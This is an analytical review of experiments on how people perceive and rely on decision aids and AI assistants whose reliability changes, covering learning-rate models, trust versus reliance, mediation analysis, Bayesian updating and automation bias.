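A version with two learning rates, called the two-kernel delta rule, did better. In this model, a person keeps one estimate that updates slowly and another that updates quickly. They normally report the slow one, but if the two differ by more than a threshold, they report the fast one, as if they had concluded that the aid has changed. In the group that started with the 60% aid, the averages were 0.03 for the slow rate, 0.38 for the fast rate and 35 points for the threshold.

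With these values, the model responds very differently to the aid's mistakes and its correct answers. If both estimates start at 60% and the aid makes three mistakes in a row, the slow estimate falls to 55% and the fast one to 14%. They now differ by more than 35 points, so the person reports the fast estimate, 14%. One correct answer raises the fast estimate to 47%, which is close enough to the slow one that the person goes back to reporting the slow estimate, now 56%.

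If both estimates start at 60% again and the aid is then right every time, the fast estimate climbs quickly and the slow one follows. The difference between them never exceeds 31 points, so the person never switches and can learn about the improvement only at the slow rate. The asymmetry arises because an estimate of 60% can fall further than it can rise. These are average values, and a person with a lower threshold or a poorer opinion of the aid would also switch when it improved. But the example shows how people could be quick to notice that an aid has become worse and slow to notice that it has become better, without any special prejudice against machines.

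The slow estimate also explains why a bad period has lasting effects. Hutchinson and colleagues found that people who had experienced low reliability gave lower estimates later, when reliability was high. In the group whose aid dropped from 90% to 30%, the average slow rate was 0.04. At that rate, an estimate of 90% would fall to about 42% during the forty bad cases. Forty cases after the aid returned to 90%, the estimate would be only about 81%.

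### How many people learn this way

Strickland and colleagues compared the two-rate model with seven others, using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The two-rate model had the best total score in seven of the eight groups. In the eighth, one person's unusual answers gave the best total to a model in which people recall a single past outcome, usually a recent one, and answer on that basis.

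The results are less consistent for individuals. For 83% of the 240 participants, one model fit clearly better than the rest, but it was not the same model for everyone. Among these participants, the two-rate model fit best for 37% of the group that started with the 60% aid and 42% of the group that started with the 90% aid. In the companion experiments, its share ranged from 17% to 48%. Its average across the eight groups was about 31%, or roughly a quarter of all participants once those with no clear best model are included. No other model did as well overall, but most people's answers did not clearly favour the two-rate model.

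In the group whose aid improved from 60% to 75%, the ordinary delta rule was the best model for another 15%. For 19%, the best model was one in which people keep their estimate until the evidence against it is strong, then change it all at once. The remaining 30% or so were the people mentioned earlier whose estimates showed no learning. These differences matter for the claim that people must notice an improvement, because the same eighty cases could change one user's estimate gradually, another's suddenly and a third's not at all.

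A model that gives every outcome equal weight was the best match for at most 9% of the people in any group. Someone who learned this way would have ended the experiment with an estimate of about 70%, since the aid that started at 60% reliability was right on 84 of the 120 vessels. They would have been slow to recognise the improvement because the aid's early results would still have counted as much as its recent ones.

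The slider may also have influenced this comparison. In earlier research that favoured the model with sudden jumps, the slider stayed where the participant had last put it, so leaving the estimate unchanged took no effort. In the vessel task it reset to 50 each time, and people had to enter a new answer whether or not they had changed their minds. Strickland and colleagues suggest that this may be why gradual learning did better in their data. They also checked whether a consistent tendency to report probabilities too high or too low could explain their results, and the two-rate model still did better.

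These learning rates come from favourable conditions. Participants had one task, saw the correct answer within moments and had to think about the aid's reliability 120 or 160 times. Strickland and colleagues expect that people with several tasks may stop keeping track when they are busy and rely on their earlier opinion. The feedback screen also made every mistake obvious, whereas at work some errors are obvious and others go unnoticed. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability*, published in *Human Factors* in March 2026, evaluates how well users can estimate a decision aid's reliability depending on their exposure to the aid and how noticeable its errors are.

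### How large a change has to be before people report it

A user's estimate of a tool's reliability can gradually rise without the user ever thinking "this has changed". Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, studied explicit judgements that reliability had changed, though only for aids that became worse. Sixty people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with the help of an aid that was right 75% or 90% of the time. After a training phase, usually of sixty cases, they worked through a hundred more, in which the aid's reliability stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points. They had to press a button marked "Failure" as soon as they thought it had fallen.

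Tan and colleagues calculated how far the aid's reliability would have to drop for a person to have a 50% chance of having pressed the button by a given point. With the 75% aid, the drop was about 10 points after forty cases, 6 after sixty and 2.5 after a hundred. With the 90% aid, it was also about 10 points after forty cases, but 4.6 after a hundred. Their estimates for the first twenty cases are above 15 points, well outside the range they tested.

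The figure of 2.5 points overstates how perceptive people were. According to the fitted model, by the end of a hundred cases a typical participant had about a 31% chance of reporting a decline that had not happened with the 75% aid, and about a 9% chance with the 90% aid. The low threshold for the 75% aid therefore partly reflects a readiness to report a decline. An aid that is wrong in one case out of four, on average, will produce some bad runs by chance, and people who are watching for a decline will mistake some of those runs for one.

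Early on, people usually missed even the larger, 10-point drop. Under the same model, a typical participant had about a 14% chance of reporting it within the first twenty cases, whichever aid they had. The drop is hard to notice that early because a 75% reliable aid makes five mistakes in twenty cases on average and a 65% reliable aid makes seven, and a difference of two can easily be luck.

An improvement may well be harder to notice than a decline. Tan and colleagues' participants knew that the aid might deteriorate and had the job of watching for it, but few users watch for a tool to get better. A decline also produces more errors, which attract attention, whereas an improvement only makes errors less frequent. When an aid goes from 90% to 95% reliable, its user has to notice that it now makes five mistakes in a hundred cases instead of ten.

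## Tools that improve while trust falls

In the vessel experiments, people estimated the chance that the aid's next answer would be right, and their estimates rose slowly when the aid improved. Other researchers have asked people how much they trust an improving aid, and some found that trust fell. If people use such an aid more anyway, greater use does not require greater trust. It might still require higher perceived reliability, because someone can believe that an aid is right more often than before and still not want to trust it.

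### From a coin toss to a perfect aid

In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, 2024), 98 people, most from a Canadian university's psychology participant pool, played a geologist sorting soil samples. An automated aid recommended "blue" or "orange". Participants then saw a picture made of blue and orange squares for 1.2 seconds and chose the colour that covered more of it. The colours were split 51 to 49, so participants could seldom be sure.

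Each person judged 300 pictures in six blocks of fifty. For 53 people, the aid was right 50% of the time in the first block, no better than chance, and improved by ten points a block until it was perfect. For the other 45, it started perfect and declined to 50%. Participants knew that its accuracy might vary from site to site, but nobody told them how it was changing or whether any answer was right. Every ten pictures, they moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how much they agreed with the statement "I can trust the automated detection system".

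Trust rose a little at first and then fell among people whose aid got worse. Among people whose aid improved, trust fell steadily from block to block. According to a summary of the study on Dalhousie University's website, their trust kept dropping through all 300 pictures, even after the aid had become perfect.

The same people gave more correct answers as the aid improved, which Rittenberg and colleagues take as a sign that these people relied on it at least some of the time. That inference is fair, but the higher scores don't show that people came to rely on the aid more. Suppose a user is right with probability *p* alone, the aid is right with probability *q*, their errors are unrelated, and the user switches to the aid's answer in a fixed share *s* of disagreements. The user's final accuracy is then (1 − *s*)*p* + *sq*. Someone who is right 75% of the time alone and switches in 40% of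 disagreements will score 65% with the 50% aid and 85% with the perfect one, a 20-point rise without any change in reliance.

In a second experiment, 49 new participants started with an aid that was 70% reliable and became perfect from the fourth block on. Their trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off. But their accuracy stayed between about 80% and 85%, without a steady upward trend.

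Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that people should start using an aid only once it is reliable enough, and suggest a target of about 70%. The evidence for a threshold is thin, partly because participants weren't randomly assigned to start at 50% or 70%. The researchers recruited the 70% group later, for the second experiment, and compared it with the earlier group. The groups also differed oddly from the start, since people with the 70% aid trusted it less in the first block than the earlier participants had trusted the 50% aid.

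### Whether use followed trust or reliability

In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) changed the order of events to find out what people did with the advice. Participants now answered first, saw the aid's recommendation, and then gave a final answer. This let the researchers measure the switch fraction, which they call dependence. The aid's reliability again rose from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50% over six blocks of fifty pictures, and participants again received no feedback.

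The researchers recruited 139 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded the 59 whose first answers were right less than 56.7% of the time, reasoning that they were probably not trying. That left 40 people in each group. The results therefore describe people who were reasonably good at the task.

Trust did not change detectably in either group, and its trend did not differ detectably between them (*p* = 0.74). The trend in the switch fraction did differ (*p* < 0.001). The fraction tended to rise among people whose aid improved and to fall among people whose aid got worse. The estimated slopes were 0.02 and −0.03, or a rise of about ten points and a fall of about fifteen from the first block to the last, while the aid's reliability changed by fifty points.

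So dependence followed actual reliability and not trust, but only in the comparison between the two groups. Neither group's slope was statistically significant on its own (*p* = 0.15 for the improving aid and 0.05 for the declining one). A *p* of 0.15 means that chance alone would produce a trend at least this strong about one time in seven. Holland and colleagues write that dependence increased in the group whose aid improved, but their data support only the weaker claim that dependence diverged between the groups. Most of that divergence may have come from people depending less on the worsening aid.

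This result counts against the idea that trust must rise before use can. Because participants were randomly assigned to a group, the difference in switching must have come from the aid, and the trust ratings showed no matching difference. But the claim that people must notice an improvement could still be true, since nobody asked participants how often they thought the aid was right. Their estimates may have risen in one group and fallen in the other while their agreement with "I can trust the automated detection system" did not change.

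Their estimates may also have stayed the same, since the switch fraction can rise just because the aid is right in more of the disagreements. This would happen if participants felt less sure, and so switched more often, when their first answer was wrong. For example, someone who is right 75% of the time alone might switch in 50% of the disagreements where their first answer was wrong and 35% of those where it was right. They would then switch in about 39% of all disagreements with the aid that is right half the time, and 50% with the perfect one. This eleven-point rise is about as large as the one Holland and colleagues estimated. If theirs happened this way, it counts against full mediation.

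### Feedback after every picture

Lack of feedback could explain why trust doesn't rise. The Dalhousie summary suggests that people with a bad aid soon decide its advice isn't worth considering and stop checking it, so they have no way to learn that it has improved. Lee and See describe this feedback loop.

Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, therefore showed participants the correct answer after every picture. Eighty people from Mechanical Turk did the colour task with an aid whose reliability rose from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50%. In the last block, people with the improving aid saw that it was right fifty times in a row.

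Trust still stayed level in both groups, and was higher throughout among people who had started with the perfect aid. Holland and Neyedli suggest that feedback may have prevented the fall in trust that Rittenberg and colleagues saw, but trust had also stayed level in the 2024 experiment, which gave no feedback. The evidence for the difference between the groups may be weaker than it looks. The test has 452 degrees of freedom, when a comparison of two groups totalling eighty people would normally have 78, so it may have treated repeated ratings by one person as if they came from several people.

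This experiment measured performance but not dependence, so it doesn't show whether people used the improving aid more. Accuracy rose and fell with the aid's reliability, as it would if everyone switched at a constant rate. Accuracy was more strongly linked to reliability among people whose aid declined. In the formula above, each extra point of the aid's reliability adds *s* points to the user's accuracy, so a stronger link suggests a higher switch fraction. Holland and Neyedli similarly conclude that people who began with the poor aid may have relied on it less throughout. If so, their low trust was accompanied by low reliance, and the poor start reduced their use of the aid even after it had improved.

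### Advice that got worse and then recovered

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, studied how people respond to a temporary drop in the quality of advice. At Paderborn University and online, 131 people sorted 216 images, first without help and then, at least a day later, with advice they believed came from an AI system. Some sorted geometric shapes by rules they had to learn, and others judged whether pictures were real photographs or AI-generated. The advice was right about 90% of the time for three blocks of 24 images, then 75%, 60% and 45% in the next three, and 90% again in the last three. Participants rated their trust and distrust five times along the way. Half had been told to be sceptical, which made little difference to how they used the advice.

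Accounts of the study differ on whether trust rose or fell after the advice got worse. The paper's abstract and a conference abstract, *Is a distrust instruction helpful when interacting with a fallible AI?*, say it rose. The paper's results section and discussion say that trust fell, distrust rose, and neither returned to its starting level when the advice recovered. Peters repeats this in his later dissertation, *Healthy Distrust in the Context of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and in a statement that Paderborn University published. The abstracts are therefore probably wrong, and this study is poor evidence that trust rises when advice gets worse. A little doubt remains because the key comparison in the results gives the third trust rating a weight of 2 and each of the first two a weight of −1, so the positive estimate reported, 0.17, would ordinarily mean that trust rose.

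Any fall in trust while the advice was bad was a sensible reaction. Trust and use diverged only after the advice became good again. Performance and participants' self-reported use of the advice then returned to their earlier levels, but participants still reported less trust than at the start.

Worse advice would have lowered performance during the bad phase even if people accepted right and wrong advice as readily as before, so the fall and recovery in the scores don't show that people stopped using the advice and then returned to it. Peters and Scharlau measured performance with *d*′, a score for telling two categories apart that ignores any general preference for one answer. For a person with no such preference, the average scores correspond to about 68% correct without advice, 84% before the dip, 75% during it and 84% after it. Over the whole session, people who had first disagreed with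 the advice adopted it in 74% of the cases where it was right and 35% of those where it was wrong. A person who is right 68% of the time alone and switches at these rates throughout would score about 87% with advice that is right 90% of the time and 73% with advice that is right 60% of the time, close to the observed 84% and 75%.

The gap between 74% and 35% probably exaggerates how well people could tell good advice from bad. "Switching" meant giving a different answer from the one they gave in the first session. Someone who had become better at the task since then would move towards right advice and away from wrong advice even if they ignored the advice.

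In Peters and Scharlau's study, participants who reported more trust did switch more often, with a correlation of 0.43. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, found that such correlations are quite low on average. These correlations all compare different people, so they don't show how one person's use changes when their trust does.

### Why trust can fall as an aid improves

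Rittenberg and colleagues favour a bad first impression as the explanation. The lasting difference between the groups in the feedback experiment supports this, as does the rise in trust among people who started with a 70% aid. But a first impression should affect trust early, and in the first block people trusted the 50% aid more than the other group trusted the 70% aid. Most of the fall in trust came later, while the aid was improving.

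High expectations may explain this better. Suppose someone starts the colour task expecting the aid to be right 93% of the time, the average that Dzindolet and colleagues' participants expected for their own aid. Without feedback, they can judge the aid only by whether it agrees with them, so they count agreements as successes and disagreements as failures. They are right 65% of the time, and they update their estimate of the aid's reliability by the delta rule, with a learning rate of 0.01.

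| Block | Aid is right | Aid agrees with the user | User's estimate at the end of the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 76% |
| 2 | 60% | 53% | 67% |
| 3 | 70% | 56% | 63% |
| 4 | 80% | 59% | 61% |
| 5 | 90% | 62% | 62% |
| 6 | 100% | 65% | 63% |

The estimate falls for four blocks while the aid improves from 50% to 80%, because the aid still looks worse than the user expected. It hardly recovers after that, because even a perfect aid agrees with this user only 65% of the time. So perceived reliability can fall while actual reliability rises, even if the user isn't biased against the aid. This is an illustration, not a fitted model, and it doesn't reproduce a decline that lasts to the end. It fits the rise in trust in the 70% group only if those participants started with lower expectations, as their lower trust in the first block suggests. It also can't explain the feedback experiment,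 where people saw the correct answers.

Fatigue may have added to the decline, since 300 nearly identical pictures are tedious and trust fell in both groups of the first experiment. But fatigue can't be the main cause unless something else offset it in all the other groups. Trust rose over the first 200 pictures in the 70% group, and it stayed level in both follow-ups, which were just as long.

Growing self-confidence is a less likely cause, because under the decision rule it should reduce reliance on the aid but need not reduce trust in it. In the 70% group, self-confidence and trust rose together. Rittenberg and colleagues also found that trust followed reliability more closely when self-confidence was higher. They suggest that confident people felt better able to assess the aid, which makes sense because they could check it only against their own answer.

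The ratings may also measure something other than a belief about accuracy. Agreeing with "I can trust the automated detection system" could mean that the aid is usually right, that it is safe to follow without looking at the picture, or that its behaviour is predictable. An aid whose accuracy keeps changing might score badly on predictability even while it improves. People may also rate the whole session, in which case the earlier mistakes still count even if the final block was perfect. In the first experiment, both versions of the aid were right on a total of 225 of the 300 pictures.

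None of these experiments asked participants how often they thought the aid was right. Peters and Scharlau acknowledge this gap in their study and recommend that future work directly measure how accurate participants think the advice is.

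## Do beliefs about accuracy carry the effect?

Full mediation means that a more reliable aid changes use only by changing people's estimate of its accuracy. To test this, researchers need to measure how reliable each person's aid was, how reliable that person thought it was, and how much they relied on it. Mediation analysis then estimates how much of the effect of reliability on reliance occurs through people's beliefs about the aid's accuracy and how much does not.

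### Dividing an effect into paths

Suppose researchers randomly assign people an aid that is right either 70% or 90% of the time. People with the better aid accept 8 percentage points more of its advice and rate its accuracy 10 points higher. Among people with the same aid, each extra point of perceived accuracy goes with 0.6 points more acceptance. Multiplying 10 by 0.6 gives an indirect effect of 6 points, which is the part that passes through belief. The other 2 points are the direct effect, the expected difference in acceptance between two people who hold the same belief but have different aids.

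If reliability increases use only through beliefs about accuracy, its direct effect on use must be zero or close to it. A statistically insignificant direct effect is not enough to establish this. If the estimate is 2 points with a margin of error of 5, the direct effect could be 7 points, which is nearly the total effect. A significant indirect effect is not enough either, because it means only that beliefs carry some of the effect.

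Randomly assigning an aid's reliability shows whether reliability changes belief, but not whether belief changes reliance, because nobody assigned the beliefs. People who like machines may rate an aid highly and also take its advice, without the rating causing the behaviour. Suppose a more reliable aid raises ratings by 10 points and acceptance of advice by 8 points, but belief has no influence on acceptance. If people who rate the same aid 10 points higher also accept 8 points more advice, only because they like machines, the analysis will attribute the whole effect of reliability to belief, when in fact all of it is direct.

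Careless ratings cause the opposite error. Suppose belief accounts for all 8 points, but half the variation in ratings among people with the same aid is noise. The estimated link between belief and reliance will then be half its true size, so only 4 points will be attributed to belief, and the other 4 will appear as a direct effect that does not exist. This may have happened in the vessel experiments, where acceptance followed the aid's true reliability more closely than people's ratings did.

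Researchers can avoid both errors by randomly assigning people's beliefs about accuracy, as Yin and colleagues tried to do with their accuracy labels. If people randomly shown "90%" follow a model more than people shown "60%", personality differences can't explain the gap. But a label may not change what people believe, and in Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment the labels barely changed people's estimates of accuracy. Assigning beliefs also doesn't show how much of a real improvement's effect on use comes from a change in beliefs.

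### One assistant, three tasks

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured beliefs and choices on every case. The 240 participants, all US adults, worked with one simulated AI assistant on three tasks: judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning a day's travel, and answering questions about pictures. Each person did ten cases of each task, with the tasks in random order, which gave 7,200 choices in total. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

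For each case, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the assistant's answer, the correct answer and their own answer if they had given one. Finally, they rated the chance that the assistant would be right next time and their confidence in their own ability, both from 0 to 100.

As Biswas and colleagues describe the procedure, participants saw the assistant's answer only after making their choice, so they could not judge the answer before deciding whether to accept it, as people in the vessel task could. This removes the most plausible way for reliability to affect reliance without changing beliefs about accuracy. Even if those beliefs accounted for the whole effect here, they might not do so for a spelling checker, whose suggestions users see before they decide.

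Beliefs about accuracy carried over from one task to the next. People who ended a task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next one with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher, depending on the statistical model. Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational because they think a rational user would start afresh with each task. That standard seems too strict, since a user who knows little about AI can reasonably take poor grammar as a hint that the travel plans will be poor too.

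*Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024) reports that people in experiments judged AI as they would judge a person, which could produce such carry-over. They took failure on an easy problem as strong evidence that the AI would fail on harder ones, but the AI's performance did not follow human ideas of difficulty.

Some of the carry-over may come from stable differences between people, since a person who thinks well of AI will give high ratings in every task. When Biswas and colleagues compared each person only with themselves, the carry-over shrank to 0.4 points per 10 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. That figure is probably too low, because the comparison uses only two task changes per person. Someone who happens to start the second task with an unusually high estimate will tend to end it high too, then start the third at a more ordinary level. This looks like negative carry-over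 and can hide real carry-over.

The same data give a rough mediation result, although the outcome is people's next belief about the assistant's accuracy, not their use of it. When the assistant had been 10 points more accurate in the previous task, people began the next one with estimates of its accuracy that were 0.9 points higher. This difference fell to 0.2 points when the analysis also included their belief at the end of the previous task. So the assistant's record seems to have mattered mostly through what people concluded from it. But the margin of error around 0.2 extends to almost 0.7, so the direct effect could be up to three-quarters of the total.

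### How far a belief should move

Biswas and colleagues compared people's changes of belief with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Their version treats a person's starting belief as if it came from *n*₀ earlier cases. After case number *t*, the belief should change by

(outcome − previous Bayesian estimate) / (*n*₀ + *t*)

where the outcome is 1 if the assistant was right and 0 if it was wrong. A large *n*₀ means that the person is sure of their starting belief and should move little.

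To estimate *n*₀, the researchers asked participants before each task how accurate they would think the assistant was if its next answer were right, and if it were wrong. Suppose someone starts with an estimate of 60% and says they would raise it to 64% after a right answer or lower it to 54% after a wrong one. The gap between those two estimates, 0.10, should equal 1/(*n*₀ + 1), so *n*₀ is 9. If the assistant's first answer is right, the estimate should rise by (1 − 0.60)/(9 + 1) = 0.04, to 64%. If the second is also right, it should rise by (1 − 0.64)/(9 + 2) = 0.033, to about 67%.

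This is the delta rule from the vessel experiments, but with a learning rate that shrinks as cases accumulate. A shrinking rate makes sense when an aid's reliability is constant, as it was within each of these tasks, but if the aid improves, the estimate of its reliability rises slowly.

Participants adjusted their estimates of accuracy in the right direction, but only by about 52% as much as Bayes' rule implies. In the example, one right answer would raise their estimate from 60% to 62%, not 64%. After nine right answers to ten picture questions, their estimate would be about 68%, compared with a Bayesian estimate of 76%. Where use depends on these beliefs, a real improvement in accuracy would therefore take longer to affect it.

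The 52% figure depends on how well people answered the hypothetical questions, and many answered them badly. Some gave inconsistent answers, such as saying they would think less of the assistant after a success. The strictest quality check left 3,430 usable changes of belief. Looser checks left up to 6,560 and gave rates of 47% to 49%. Careless answers also add noise to the benchmark, which tends to pull the estimated rate toward zero, so people may have underreacted less than these rates suggest.

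### From belief to delegation

People handed over more cases when they had just rated the assistant more highly. Biswas and colleagues estimated this link with logistic regression, which predicts the odds of a choice (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). The coefficients in the table below are for a change from 0% to 100% in belief or self-confidence, so the table also gives the effect of a 10-point rise.

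| Factors in the model | Coefficient for belief | Coefficient for self-confidence | Effect of 10 more points on the odds of handing over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 1.82 | – | +20% |
| Self-confidence | – | −1.12 | −11% |
| Belief and self-confidence | 1.92 | −1.54 | +21% for belief, −14% for self-confidence |
| Belief and personal traits | 1.76 | – | +19% |

If someone hands over 30% of cases, believing the assistant to be 10 points more accurate would raise that share to about 34%. This is a gradual response, whereas under the decision rule, people who can't see the answer should switch completely to the assistant once they think it is better than they are.

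The personal traits in the last row include a general tendency to trust automation. This trait could produce a false link between belief and reliance, because people with more of it rated the assistant higher before seeing any of its work and also handed over more cases. Controlling for it lowered the coefficient for belief only from 1.82 to 1.76. People also stated each belief before making the choice it predicts, which supports an effect of belief on reliance. The link therefore does not seem to be just a by-product of general trust in automation, although other traits could still be responsible and the analysis partly compares different people with one another.

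In their introduction, Biswas and colleagues write that self-confidence did not predict delegation once they took beliefs into account, but in their results it reduced delegation on its own and reduced it more when belief was in the model. The abstract is closer to the results because it includes an independent effect of self-confidence, but it also presents belief as the main driver. The difference in size between the coefficients, 1.92 and 1.54, is small given their margins of error of about 0.6 each.

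Both coefficients grew when the researchers put belief and self-confidence in the same model. This would happen if people who rated the assistant highly also tended to rate themselves highly, so that each rating partly hid the effect of the other. The coefficients were nearly equal and opposite, as we would expect if people compare the assistant with themselves. The only ratings that failed to predict people's choices were the confidence ratings they gave before the first case of a task, perhaps because they did not yet know how hard the task was.

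Any direct effect of accuracy, apart from belief, is harder to assess. At the same level of belief and the same point in a task, the odds of handing over were more than twice as high for travel as for grammar, and more than three times as high for pictures as for grammar. The assistant was most accurate on pictures and least accurate on grammar, so this is the pattern a direct effect would produce. The difference between pictures and grammar that belief leaves unexplained is at least as large as the roughly threefold increase in odds that the 60-point accuracy gap would have produced through belief if people's beliefs had matched the true accuracies exactly.

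But each task was always paired with the same level of accuracy, so we can't tell an effect of accuracy from an effect of the task. People may have preferred judging sentences to working out a travel plan, or felt surer of their English than of their general knowledge. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks were not equally difficult, but argue that they needed the fixed pairing to follow the same person through several levels of accuracy. They could have done that while varying the pairing between people, so that one person used an assistant that was 90% accurate on grammar and 30% accurate on pictures, and another used the reverse.

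Biswas and colleagues also planned to add the assistant's last outcome to the model, to see whether people's choices depended on their beliefs or on what the assistant had actually done. They report no coefficient from that analysis, so their conclusion that people's reliance depends on their beliefs and not on the assistant's performance lacks the comparison that would support it. A single outcome would have been a crude measure of reliability anyway, since even the 30% assistant was sometimes right.

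### Trust in a swarm of drones

Earlier experiments had produced conflicting results on whether reliability affects reliance through trust. In *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions*, Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass (2020) asked 32 people to supervise a swarm of drones that searched for targets. The swarm recommended whether to collect each potential target, and the supervisor accepted or rejected the recommendation. The researchers varied how reliable the recommendations were and measured the supervisors' trust and behaviour.

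Researchers found a significant indirect effect of reliability on reliance through trust. They compared each person with themselves at different levels of reliability, so a lasting fondness for machines can't explain the result. A passing mood still could, because they measured trust but did not control it experimentally. The finding also concerns trust rather than perceived accuracy, and it doesn't show how large the direct effect of reliability is.

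Higher reliability led people to accept more correct recommendations, but also to reject fewer incorrect ones. If the second result means people accepted a larger share of the incorrect recommendations, they were probably doing more than judging each one on its merits. It was hard to establish this in the vessel task.

Holland and colleagues, by contrast, found that trust stayed flat while people's use of a changing aid diverged. The two results are compatible, because reliability can affect reliance through trust only if it changes trust and trust changes reliance. Without feedback, Holland and colleagues' participants had little reason to revise their trust. Mediation studies may disagree partly because they differed in how easily people could see that reliability had changed.

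### Changing one's mind about a face

Researchers can also study belief by measuring how far people move toward a recommendation after seeing it. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 US residents 160 photographs each and asked for the probability that the person pictured was over 21. Participants then saw an AI assistant's recommendation, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answer. The assistant was right about 76% of the time. Participants' answers were on the correct side of 50% about 62% of the time before the recommendation and 66% after it.

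Participants left their answer unchanged in 78.6% of cases, mostly when the assistant's answer matched theirs. When the assistant's answer was "over", people who had put the probability that the person was over 21 between 40% and 50% raised it by about 8 percentage points on average. People who had been almost sure that the person was under 21 raised it much more, from an average of 2.5% to 31.8%.

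Bayes' rule gives a different pattern. The assistant said "over" for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were under, so an answer of "over" should multiply the odds that someone is over 21 by 82.5/30, or 2.75. Someone who starts at 45% should go to 69%, and someone who starts at 2.5% should go only to about 7%. By this standard, people reacted too little when they were unsure and far too much when they were nearly certain. Perhaps people who enter 2% are less certain than that, and a contrary opinion reminds them of their doubts.

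Kovach and colleagues warn that this standard holds only if the assistant's errors are unrelated to what participants see in the picture. That is doubtful, because a teenager who looks thirty may fool both the participant and the assistant. For people who don't know how accurate the assistant is, there is no single Bayesian answer. Almost any revision is correct under some assumption about how the assistant works; the exception is a move away from complete certainty. The Bayesian benchmark in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues is better justified, because it concerns beliefs about the assistant itself and people saw whether each of its answers was right.

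Kovach and colleagues randomly told half the participants how accurate the assistant was, including its overall accuracy of 76%. At the end, they asked everyone how often it had been right. The average estimate was 68.2% in the informed group and 67.0% in the uninformed group, a difference well within the range of chance. The two groups also revised their answers in much the same way.

People who believed the assistant was more accurate moved further toward its recommendations, and people who were more confident in their own first answers moved less. The researchers measured this movement as a weight between 0 and 1, where 0 means ignoring a contrary recommendation and 1 means moving all the way to the nearest probability the person considers consistent with it. The average weight was 0.34. It was 0.034 higher for each additional 10 points of believed accuracy and 0.028 lower for each additional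 10 points of confidence.

This is weaker evidence about the effect of belief than the link Biswas and colleagues found, because participants gave these ratings after the last of the 160 photographs. Someone who had often followed the assistant may have rated it highly to justify doing so.

The two groups behaved similarly, but beliefs could still have an effect too small for this experiment to detect. The information detectably raised one belief by 5.8 points: the estimate of how often the assistant was right when it said "over". If belief affects weight as strongly as the ratings suggest, that increase would add only about 0.02 to the weight, while the margin of error on the difference between the groups was about 0.07.

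## Cues that make a tool seem more accurate than it is

Kovach and colleagues told people how accurate their assistant was, and this hardly changed what they believed or did. Features that carry much less information can have larger effects. A tool may seem more accurate because it gives reasons, sounds confident or agrees with its user, and a developer can change its reasons or tone without making its answers more accurate. If people then use the tool more, their perception of its reliability may matter as much as the claim implies, but its actual reliability does not explain the increase.

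### Automation bias

Automation bias is the habit of relying on a machine's cue instead of looking for oneself. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists, distinguishes two kinds of error that this bias can cause. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when a radiologist orders a biopsy because software marked a harmless shadow. An omission error is missing something the aid did not flag, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour because the software left it unmarked.

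Following wrong advice is a sign of bias only when the person had contrary information, or could easily have found it, and gave it too little weight. Someone who has no way to check an aid that is right 95% of the time should usually follow it, even though they will sometimes be wrong as a result.

A high opinion of the machine encourages such errors, because people who think it is better than they are see no point in checking it. But they need to check it to find out that they are mistaken. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time, and its user checks one answer in five, catches every error in those answers, and assumes that the rest are right. In 100 cases the aid makes 20 errors and she finds about four, so she thinks it is 96% accurate. If she then checks only one answer in twenty, she will find about one error in the next 100 cases and think it is 99% accurate. In general, she will perceive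 a reliability of 1 − *c*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the aid's actual reliability and *c* is the share of its answers she checks.

This user would also hardly notice an improvement. If she checks one answer in five and the aid's accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, her estimate of it rises only from 96% to 98%. Unlike Lee and See's feedback loop, in which distrust keeps people from finding out that a tool has improved, this one keeps people who trust a tool from finding out how bad it was.

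The loop depends on her counting unchecked answers as correct. If she based her estimate only on the twenty answers she checked, she would get the right figure, 80%. Omission errors are harder to learn from because, to find them, she would have to search the images the software left unmarked, which is the work it was supposed to save her.

### Explanations that look sensible

In Nourani, Kabir and colleagues' *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (2019), users could see at a glance whether each answer was right, so they had little need to judge the tool by appearances. Sixty students looked at forty photographs of cats and dogs, each with a label that a computer had supposedly chosen. The researchers scripted the labels to be right 95% of the time for some students and 70% for others. Some students saw only the labels, while others also saw highlighted areas that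 supposedly explained each label. One group saw "strong" explanations, which highlighted telling features such as eyes, ears and snouts, and another saw "weak" ones, which highlighted the background or plain patches of fur.

The students then predicted whether the system would correctly label each of fifty new photographs, and afterward estimated its accuracy as a percentage. Those who had seen weak explanations underestimated the system on both measures. The type of explanation accounted for 28.5% of the variance in how far the predictions were from the system's true accuracy, and 13.0% of the variance in how far the direct estimates were from it.

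The system did not seem more accurate with strong, sensible-looking explanations than with none. With about twenty students for each type of explanation, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. It does show that odd-looking explanations can make a tool seem worse.

The low predictions may also have been reasonable. If a program seems to recognise dogs by the grass behind them, people have reason to expect it to fail on a dog indoors, even if it has done well so far. This could explain why the weak explanations affected predictions about new photographs more than they affected the overall estimate.

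Nourani and colleagues measured perceived accuracy, not reliance, so we don't know whether the students would have used the system less. But their result suggests that perceived reliability can fall when a tool improves. A developer might replace a classifier with a more accurate one that highlights features people find irrelevant, and users might think the new one is worse.

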